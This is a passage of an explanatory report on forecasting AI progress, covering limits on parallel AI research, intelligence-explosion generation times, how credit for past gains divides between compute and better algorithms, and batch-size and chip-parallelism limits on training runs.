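If r is only 1.2, the ceiling has to rise by more than 78% with each doubling for growth to accelerate. Even an accurate estimate of r is therefore not enough to predict an explosion.

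The height of the ceiling today also matters. Suppose a thousand times as many researchers as now could work productively with current tools, and this ceiling rises by 64% with each doubling of efficiency. A workforce that doubled only when efficiency did would need about 35 doublings to reach the ceiling. But a company that replaced several thousand people with 20 million equally productive AI copies would reach it immediately. Nobody has measured the height of the ceiling or how fast it rises.

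### Ten experiments in a row

One of Trammell's two reasons for expecting a ceiling is that experiments have serial depth. Suppose a discovery takes ten experiments of three days each, and researchers need the result of one to design the next. It will take thirty days, however many chips are available. A company with a hundred times as many chips could pursue a hundred such discoveries at once, but it would still wait thirty days for the first.

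Researchers can partly get around this by running later experiments before they know which ones they will need. If each result can lead to only two possible next experiments, they can run both alongside the current one. This completes two steps every three days, so they finish in 15 days with 15 experiments instead of ten. To finish everything in three days, they would need 1,023 experiments, or over a billion if each result can lead to ten possible next experiments. As with other parallel research, they must also be able to list the possibilities in advance.

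Faster thinking doesn't remove the wait for experiments either. If human researchers spend four days planning before each experiment, the whole project takes 70 days. AI researchers who think 30 times as fast would finish in about 31 days, and infinitely fast ones would still need 30 days to run the experiments. The speedup is therefore limited to about 2.3, as Amdahl's law predicts when the experiments are the serial part.

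Researchers can shorten the 30 days only by running each experiment faster or running fewer of them. Chips that work twice as fast would cut the time to 15 days. Smaller tests would help if they gave the same information. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, but that small experiments may reveal little about which methods work at the largest scale.

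Better guesses would save time by making some experiments unnecessary. Researchers who could reliably predict five of the ten results would finish in 15 days. But if each prediction independently has a 90% chance of being right, all five will be right only 59% of the time, compared with 95% if each has a 99% chance. A wrong guess early on can ruin the experiments that follow, so skipping steps saves much more time for a researcher with excellent judgement than for one with good judgement.

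Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* goes further, arguing that if compute for experiments is the limit, it makes sense to run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's. That seems too strong, because copies with ordinary ideas can still write code and analyse results, which shortens the time between experiments. But once that time is close to zero, only better ideas or faster experiments can help.

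### How short one round can get

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Oxford University researcher Toby Ord (2026) studies the whole cycle in which one AI system helps to build a better one, and calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time". Most forecasters model this process with continuous equations, as if each improvement fed back immediately. Ord treats it as a series of separate rounds and shows that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, so the generation times must add up to a finite total. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total, even though they also shrink toward zero.

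He illustrates this with a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed at which these systems work, so it halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

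But if no round can take less than three months, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, so after four years the computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. They then double every three months, or 16-fold a year. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity but still allows extremely fast growth. Ord expects something like this, with growth accelerating as AI shortens the rounds, continuing at a high but steady exponential rate, and then levelling off near some limit.

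Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ord doubts that such loops could sustain an explosion on their own, because the improvements would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Designing better pretraining, the main phase of training, takes months, and developing a successor to the current method of printing chips could take decades.

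According to Chan and colleagues, training runs appear to be the most significant slow step, since they can take three months or more. If AI progress became ten times faster, the field would advance as much during a three-month run as it previously did in two and a half years, so the model's design would be badly out of date by the time it was ready. Developers might avoid this by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training to reach a given level of performance. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow steps would delay progress.

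### Replies from supporters of parallel research

Chan and colleagues accept part of Trammell's criticism, and they include Eth and Davidson, whose earlier analysis used the standard model. They write that the standard models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour. Economists have checked these models against growth of a few percent a year, and in the limit the models imply infinite progress in finite time, which can't happen if some problems must be solved in sequence.

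By the paper's calculation, the pace of progress could still rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if the returns to research stay near recent estimates and no other bottleneck appears. The calculation uses a λ of 1.40, the average of estimates for three areas of AI research. That value implies that ten times as many researchers make progress 25 times as fast, the reverse of what Brooks described. With λ at 0.7 and the same r, the tenfold rise takes about 2.7 years, so parallelization losses affect the timing considerably even without a ceiling.

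Davidson argued against an earlier critic that the parallelization penalty is small, and the same arguments apply here. When spending on a field rises, salaries rise too, so the number of researchers grows less than the budget, and the disappointing results can be mistaken for a failure to work in parallel. The average quality of human researchers also falls as a field expands, whereas AI copies are all equally good. Both points suggest that AI researchers would lose less from working in parallel than the history of human research implies.

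He also points out that a company could run fewer copies at higher speed. If the same chips could run either a million copies at normal speed or 10,000 copies at 100 times that speed, the faster copies would make progress about four times as fast at λ = 0.7. This advantage grows as the losses from parallel work increase. This is a good reply to the coordination problem, but the faster copies would still have to wait just as long for each experiment to finish.

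Trammell accepts that AIs would have several advantages over human researchers. Copies can share code, experiment logs and context without years of education, so switching from people to AI could raise the ceiling a great deal at once. Each copy can also get better, including at judging which research to pursue, and models presumably won't leave to start rival companies. But he disputes that a large jump makes the ceiling infinite.

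AI researchers could also raise the ceiling by building simulators and coordination tools. Trammell replies that building these tools is also research, with its own steps that must happen in order. In the simplified model, the disagreement is about the value of m. Someone who thinks AI systems will be unusually good at organizing AI research should expect a high value, but there is little evidence either way.

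### Copies that make the same mistakes

AI copies are easy to coordinate because they have identical weights, but those weights also give them the same biases. Trammell calls this a severe limitation of current models. He writes that a hundred copies of Albert Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

Trying many approaches at once helps less when the teams share biases. If 20 independent teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose the teams are copies of one model. On half of all problems they share a blind spot and none can succeed, while on the rest each has an independent 20% chance. Each copy still succeeds 10% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is only 49%, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 50%.

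Correlated errors also limit how much copies gain by pooling their judgement. Suppose n copies each estimate how well an experiment will work, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. If all the estimates are equally accurate, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ at 0.2, a hundred copies are worth 4.8 independent judges, and a million copies are worth 5.

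Trammell expects the problem to shrink. Neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, so developers could eventually use fine-tuning and continual learning (in which a model keeps learning as it works) to make AI teams more varied than human ones. This might make coordination somewhat harder, because copies with different training would have to explain more to one another. Experiments can also expose a mistake that every copy shares, but only if at least one copy chooses to test the relevant question.

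### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or make the group harder to coordinate. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves.

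The problem he suggests is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Programmers already compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. According to Metacritic Capital's *Recursive self-improvement*, they cut the time from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025.

The test has to distinguish duplicated work from improvements getting harder to find. If 100 agents achieve only ten times as much in a day as one agent does, either could be the cause. Comparing them with one agent working for 100 days would help show which. If that agent also achieves only ten times as much as it did on its first day, improvements have become harder to find, and working in parallel probably isn't the cause.

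Trammell also suggests looking back at the improvements people have made to NanoGPT. If each one helps about as much without the others, separate teams could have found them all at the same time. If some help only in combination, people probably had to find them in sequence. For example, a change might save no training time alone but halve it after another change. A team that tested it first would think it was useless.

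Even a good result on NanoGPT might not apply to the largest models. Agents can finish ten consecutive three-minute runs in half an hour, while ten consecutive three-month runs would take two and a half years. The test would mostly measure duplication and coordination, so it could suggest a much higher ceiling than researchers would face with long training runs.

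## How much of past progress came from computing power and how much from better methods

Forecasts of how fast AI researchers could improve AI start from how fast methods have improved so far. That history is also the most direct evidence on whether compute or better methods contributed more to progress. Training compute is fairly easy to estimate from a model's size and the amount of data it trained on. Researchers can't observe progress in methods directly, so they infer it by comparing how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same performance.

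### Dividing the credit

Suppose a developer's training compute quadruples in a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given score to a third. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. To divide the credit, people usually take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Compute gets log 4 / log 12, or 56%, of the credit, and methods get the other 44%.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts annual growth at fivefold for compute and twofold to sixfold for efficiency. Those rates imply that compute accounts for 47% to 70% of the combined growth, measured on a log scale.

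To estimate the gain from methods, researchers collect models with known compute, release dates and scores, and fit a formula that predicts the score from compute and release date. Suppose ten times the compute raises a score by 20 points, and models released a year later score 10 points higher with the same compute. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold increase is about a 3.2-fold increase, so a year of better methods raises the score as much as using about 3.2 times the compute.

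### The estimate of 2024

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted such a formula to the text-prediction scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling law that has separate terms for parameters and training tokens, and multiplied both quantities by factors that grow with the release date, so that a later model counts as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

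The central estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). At that rate, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounts for 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also divided the credit with Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over the possible orders in which the factors could have improved. In the twelvefold example, if compute grows first, it adds 3 by raising effective compute from 1 to 4, and better methods then add 8. If methods improve first, they add only 2 and compute adds 9. The averages are 6 for compute and 5 for methods. When they applied this approach to the predicted performance of pairs of real models, larger models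 and datasets got 60 to 95% of the credit, and methods got 5 to 40%. Methods got 41% of the credit for the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 7% for the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3, because developers had started spending far more on compute.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no pair of models in the data comes close to showing a 22,000-fold gain. Compute and methods also improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When the team reran the analysis on updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year, according to Epoch AI.

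Another problem, according to *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025), is that the formula assumes all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Some have better methods than others, and developers choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If a developer with excellent methods can lead the field with modest data, the fit will underestimate the effect of extra data and attribute too much of the progress to the passage of time.

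The exponent on data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit. At face value, this gap means that the fit overstates the rate of progress ninefold, and that methods become only about 12% more efficient each year, rather than nearly three times as efficient. Whitfill treats this as a first estimate because the exponents could differ for other reasons. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit instead understates the rate of progress.

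### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher chooses both the method and the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by retraining old designs. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying these gains by the gain from replacing the LSTM, the standard network for text before the Transformer, predicts a total of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and one further change in architecture raise it to about 76-fold, almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

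The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team extended the curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023, and got the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
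| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain, and both help more at larger scale. The total gain is about 2.1-fold a year. Changes that help equally at every scale contribute only 9% a year, the slowest of the four estimates that Tadepalli pools. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the roughly 32-fold hardware gain from Moore's law.

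The extrapolation is the weak point. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and the curve extends to a scale about 100,000 times larger. Over that range, a small error in its slope changes the result a lot. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might also have narrowed the gap.

On the other hand, the breakdown may understate how much depends on scale. It assumes a fixed 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which this gain is estimated at 7x and 20x for large runs and grows with compute.

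In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article on Epoch AI's site, Josephson (2025) sorts individual methods in a similar way. Compute-independent methods help both small and large models, while compute-dependent methods help only at scale and can even harm small models. Multi-query attention, for example, mainly saves memory, and because memory wasn't scarce for small models in 2019, its value became clear only later. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and found that three compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Published gains for compute-dependent methods, mostly the Transformer and its variants, were factors of 10 to 50 or more.

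The team tested only one model size, so the sorting relies heavily on other people's results. The LSTM experiments also complicate it. The modern Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute even at the easy target, which would make it compute-independent by Josephson's definition. A researcher with a small machine could have seen that the Transformer was better, but it became hundreds of times better only in very large runs. So finding a method may take much less compute than getting the full benefit from it.

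### Progress measured by task length

How well a model predicts text is only a rough guide to what it can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead uses METR's time horizons for software tasks. It compares models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share training methods but differ in compute. Within a family, ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

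Training compute for leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. At the families' rate, this growth alone would double horizons about once a year, but from 2019 to 2025 they doubled every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the difference to better methods, which they estimate had the same effect as multiplying compute by 3.5 each year, with an interval of about 2 to 37.

Tadepalli estimates that software accounts for 46% of horizon growth by dividing the logarithms of these two growth rates. The uncertainty in the 3.5 gives that share a range of 31 to 71%. The estimate also depends on whether two families of openly available models represent other developers' models, and the researchers measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does.

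### Why the estimates differ by a factor of ten or more

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of efficiency gains that nearly agree: a halving of the required computing power every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year) from Ho and colleagues, a guess of 4-fold a year from Dario Amodei, and 3-fold a year based on the prices of open models. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the price estimate is for running a finished model, while the halving time is for training one. Published estimates for training range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

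The figure of 60 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line for each level of a capability index, showing how the compute needed to reach that level changed over time. On a weighted average of the lines, the required compute falls 60-fold a year, while the median is 16-fold. Such lines often rest on very few models. Epoch AI gives an extreme example: GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models alone would imply a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million-fold a year.

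The estimated pace of algorithmic progress also depends on the benchmark and target score, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that this choice can change the estimate about tenfold. Early models can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so better methods appear to have contributed little. They might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes better methods appear responsible for almost all the progress.

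The estimated rate of progress also depends on which developers are included. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. The least compute used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among ten major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over the 26 months from January 2023, when a model first passed that score, these declines are equivalent to about 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

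Estimates also differ in whether they count better data as a better method. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of the public training recipes and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year, far less than the factor of 44 expected if the two gains multiplied. This estimate is so low partly because many improvements make little difference in such small runs.

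Beren Millidge had already argued for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he saw signs that new architectures, optimizers and reinforcement learning were starting to contribute more. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible. A gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and its design doesn't look different enough to explain that. If that's right, the usual split between compute and "algorithms" credits model design with a good deal of progress that came from work on data.

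The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters if compute grows 4 times a year.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small runs with public recipes and data | 1.57 | 75% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known changes in design, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1 | 65% |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 58% |
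| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks | 3.5 | 53% |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including training after the main phase | 10 | 38% |
| MIRI | Matching an index score that earlier models reached | 16 to 60 | 25 to 33% |

The MIRI estimate is about matching a level of ability that someone has already reached. Compute may matter more for reaching it first. Mertens and colleagues credit compute with 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, and 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best at the end. They conclude that scale drives advances at the frontier, while better methods mostly reduce the compute needed for existing abilities.

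This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of those two models. The estimated increase in compute between them is nearly 5,000-fold, whereas growth of 5 times a year would give about 25-fold over two years. GPT-4 was already available during the first period and was much stronger than Llama 2. Llama 2 was trained with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a 5,000-fold increase would mean GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times as much as the largest training run Epoch AI knows of.

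Their data also show that methods improved by a factor of 7.5 across all developers between the two periods, or about 3.5 times a year. Compute grew 4 to 5 times a year, so by this comparison it would account for only a little over half of the progress. The distinction between leading and catching up is sensible, but 88% is probably too high.

### Why a clean split fails

Even perfect measurements wouldn't give one correct split between compute and methods, because the gain from each depends on the other. In the experiments on the LSTM and the Transformer, newer methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale and, by extrapolation, about 3,360 at the scale of 2023. If compute had not grown, most of the gain from methods would not have appeared. But if developers had kept the LSTM, they would have needed thousands of times more compute to get the same results. Most of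 the progress can therefore be credited to either compute or methods, and the two shares add up to far more than 100%.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built with the same methods. Their efficiency appears to rise 63% a year relative to the LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, but it is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who uses the LSTM as the baseline could therefore record rapid progress in methods even when the methods haven't changed.

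Many economic models treat doubling efficiency as equivalent to doubling compute, which ignores this dependence on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for efficiency estimates at several scales to separate the two effects.

Developers also use compute to find better methods. Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in methods depends only on the compute available for experiments. In their model, if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would also grow half as fast. The 46% share credited to methods could therefore ultimately come from compute too. But the paper assumes, and doesn't show, that researchers' ideas contribute so little. When the model also includes researchers' labour, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

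According to Forethought, compute also helps by making methods that improve with scale easier to notice as runs get larger. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might beat the LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, and no researcher could miss that. On this view, growing compute made some discoveries almost inevitable, so the people who made them sped up progress by less than the gains from those discoveries suggest.

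Better methods also make large amounts of compute usable, as the problems with optimizers at large scale showed. Patel and Han argue that this was the main value of new training recipes. Such a recipe may save no compute in a small test, so the usual accounting would count the result as a gain from the chips.

### Small models and labs with less compute

If design matters more, a clever small system should sometimes beat much larger ones. This happened in 2025 on the ARC puzzles, in which a solver uses a few example pairs of coloured grids to work out the rule that turns one into the other. That October, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. It scored about 45% on the first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and about 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Several well-known language models with thousands of times as many parameters did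 worse. The model revises its answer by running the same small network repeatedly, so it makes up for its size with many sequential steps.

Its lead didn't last. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and 54% on ARC-AGI-2. A newer series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize organisation measured a roughly fourfold jump on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 with Claude Opus 5, another large general model.

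The tiny model shows that a good design can replace an enormous amount of compute on one kind of problem. It is weak evidence about general intelligence, because the model was trained specifically on such puzzles and can do nothing else. The large models that overtook it don't show that compute matters more, since they used new reasoning methods as well as more compute.

Labs that stay close to the leaders with less compute are a better test, because their models are general. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. Josephson attributes the savings to DeepSeek's lower-precision arithmetic, its mixture-of-experts design, and a form of attention that needs less memory. He adds that the most important of these methods work best at scale, so a lab with very little compute could not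 have gained as much from them. The figures also leave out the experiments before the final runs.

DeepSeek looks less exceptional in a comparison by Mertens and colleagues, who put its compute efficiency at 2.3 times that of small developers. Microsoft's is 60.5 times, the highest figure they mention. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic data generated by larger models, and the usual estimate of a model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train those larger models.

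Distillation raises the same problem. If a company trains a model on the outputs of a 10^26 FLOP model and nearly matches its performance with 10^25 FLOP, the company appears almost ten times as efficient. But it might have needed much more compute without the larger model.

Epoch AI thinks distillation may have helped DeepSeek get close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, but notes that such a quick catch-up would be unsurprising if efficiency improves several-fold each year. Both explanations concern how a lab can catch up with fewer resources. A lab that reached a new level of general ability before anyone else, with far less compute than its rivals and without using a larger model's outputs, would be stronger evidence for the importance of design.

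## How far one training run can be split across chips

Training compute has grown largely because developers use more chips per run. The first Transformer took 8 chips and 12 hours in 2017, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips for around two months. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model trained on more than 100,000 chips.

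Developers have to split large training runs across many chips. A single chip would need thousands of years for a run the size of Grok 4's, and the model might not fit in its memory. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), training often needs 4 to 10 times as much memory as the parameters alone.

### Inside a training step

Each training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text. The data pass through the model's layers in order, and each layer mostly multiplies its inputs by large grids of parameters, called matrices. In the backward pass, the chips compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. This pass runs from the last layer to the first and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Finally, in the update, the optimizer adjusts every parameter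 slightly to lower the loss.

A model's layers have to run in order because each one needs the output of the one before. Training steps also have to run in order, since a gradient is accurate only for the parameters used to compute it. If a developer computed the next ten gradients simultaneously, all ten would estimate the slope at the current parameters. Training requires the slopes at ten successive points, and each point is unknown until the earlier updates are done.

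For example, a training run on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 350,000 steps. If the model has 100 blocks with two matrix multiplications each, every step needs 200 multiplications in a row for the forward pass and another 200 for the backward pass. The whole run therefore needs 140 million matrix multiplications done one after another.

### Four ways to divide the work

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to divide a step among chips.

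Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups work independently until the end of the backward pass, when they add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. Each copy receives about two numbers for every parameter, or about 140 billion numbers per step for a model with 70 billion parameters. Adding copies hardly changes that amount, and the exchange happens only once per step. Batch size limits data parallelism, because more copies are useful only if the batch has more data to give them.

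Tensor parallelism divides the matrices within a layer. Each chip holds part of a matrix and computes part of the result, and the chips must combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications. Tensor parallelism requires the most frequent communication of the four methods, so in 2024 developers used it only over very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink.

Splitting a training run is also limited by the speed of each chip's own memory, because it leaves each chip with smaller matrices to multiply. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² memory reads and writes, so halving d reduces the arithmetic eightfold and the data movement only fourfold. Nvidia's H100 chip can do 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low precision but can read or write only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second. With matrices of fewer than about 900 rows, it spends more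 time moving numbers than multiplying them.

Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different chips, like an assembly line. Each stage sends only its outputs to the next stage, so there is little traffic. But if a whole batch goes through eight stages at once, only one stage is working at any time and seven-eighths of the chips are idle. Developers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces that follow one another through the stages. With P stages and m pieces, the idle share is

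(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

When a model is split into 8 pipeline stages and each batch into 32 pieces, each stage is idle 18% of the time. A newer schedule can remove this idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage is waiting for, but it needs about twice the memory. Both schedules need a batch large enough to cut into many pieces.

Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Different chips hold different experts, and each token's data go to the chip that holds the expert it needs. The number of experts limits how many chips they can be spread across, and some chips will be idle if too many tokens need the same expert.

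Developers usually combine several methods because each one needs more communication as it splits the work more ways, and combining them multiplies the number of chips without increasing any single split. The Falcon-180B run, for example, used 64 copies of the model, each divided into 8 pipeline stages, with every stage split across 8 chips, for a total of 4,096 chips.

So far this has worked well. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports that large training runs achieve 40% to 70% of their chips' peak rate. Denain and Wu assume only 15% to 35%, and the higher figures may come from unusually well-run projects, but even in the lower range thousands of chips do a lot of useful work together. But with all four methods, training steps must still be done in order. Finishing in fewer steps requires learning more from each one, usually by using larger batches.

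### The trade-off between time and data

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient for all the data, and its random error shrinks as the batch grows. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much this helps. For an update of size ε, the expected reduction in loss is approximately

reduction = aε − ½(c + v/B)ε²

Here a measures how steep the slope is, c measures how quickly the slope changes (so that a large update overshoots), v measures the noise from a single example, and B is the number of examples in the batch. The best update size is a/(c + v/B), and it reduces the loss by a²/(2(c + v/B)). With an unlimited batch the noise disappears and the reduction is a²/(2c). A batch of size B therefore achieves this fraction of the largest possible reduction:

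1 / (1 + Bₙ/B), where Bₙ = v/c

Bₙ is called the noise scale. Suppose it stays constant during training, and that a run with unlimited batches would take S_min steps to reach some target loss. With batches of size B, the number of steps S and the number of examples E are

S = S_min(1 + Bₙ/B)

E = B × S = S_min(B + Bₙ)

E is smallest when the batch is tiny, which gives E_min = S_min × Bₙ. Rearranging the two equations gives S/S_min − 1 = Bₙ/B and E/E_min − 1 = B/Bₙ, and multiplying these together gives

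(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

If a run takes twice the minimum number of steps, the first bracket equals 1, so the second must also equal 1, and the run needs twice the minimum data. This happens when B = Bₙ. McCandlish and colleagues call E_min/S_min the critical batch size, which in this derivation equals the noise scale.

| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
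|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Compute is roughly proportional to the data processed, so raising the batch from the critical size to ten times that size takes 5.5 times as much compute and reduces the number of steps by only 45%. The minimum number of steps limits the speedup, like the serial fraction in Amdahl's law, because adding chips cannot reduce it.

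McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten. That size ranged from tens of thousands of examples for classifying images to millions for playing the video game Dota 2. They also found that the noise scale rises during training. A model that already predicts well makes subtler mistakes, so it takes more examples to tell which changes would still help. They acknowledged that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", including that training uses a simpler optimizer than the ones developers use for language models.

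### Critical batch sizes in language models

Those assumptions mattered. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly for two of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took copies of each model saved at different points in training and continued training each copy several times, using a different batch size each time. After 2 billion more tokens, they found the largest batch size that had not made the loss noticeably worse.

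The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale, a shortcut that OpenAI had mentioned in its GPT-3 report, underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. The error is more striking because Merrill and colleagues used a stricter definition. They looked for a batch that wastes almost no data, while training at the critical batch in the 2018 theory takes twice the minimum amount of data.

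They then retrained the smaller model, starting with a small batch and doubling it twice during training as the critical batch size rose. The new run took 43% fewer steps and reached a slightly lower loss. A fixed batch must be small enough for the start of training or it will harm the run, so much of the saving comes from not keeping the batch that small throughout.

The critical batch size also grows with the total amount of training data and depends little on the size of the model, according to two sets of measurements cited in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026). In one set, Zhang and colleagues found that it grows as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the full formula as 22.91 × D^0.47, while Epoch AI gives the coefficient as 17.75. For 1.4 trillion training tokens, the two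 versions give critical batch sizes of about 12 million and 9 million tokens.

With either coefficient, a run with 100 times the data can use batches about 9 times as large, which allows it to be split across more chips, but it still needs about 11 times as many sequential steps.

A better optimizer can let a developer use more chips for one training run by making larger batches practical. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the Muon optimizer with the widely used AdamW. On a model with 72 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, Muon reached a lower loss with twice AdamW's batch size. The researchers also tried three times the batch size on a 30-billion-parameter model. Larger batches tended to do worse early in training and then overtake the smaller ones, so a short test could have led someone to reject them. If doubling the batch size loses nothing, the run needs half as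 many sequential steps.

Developers can also use batches larger than the most efficient size. *Power Lines* (2025) points out that this still shortens training, though the result is worse for the same amount of data. A company racing to release a model might reasonably accept that tradeoff.

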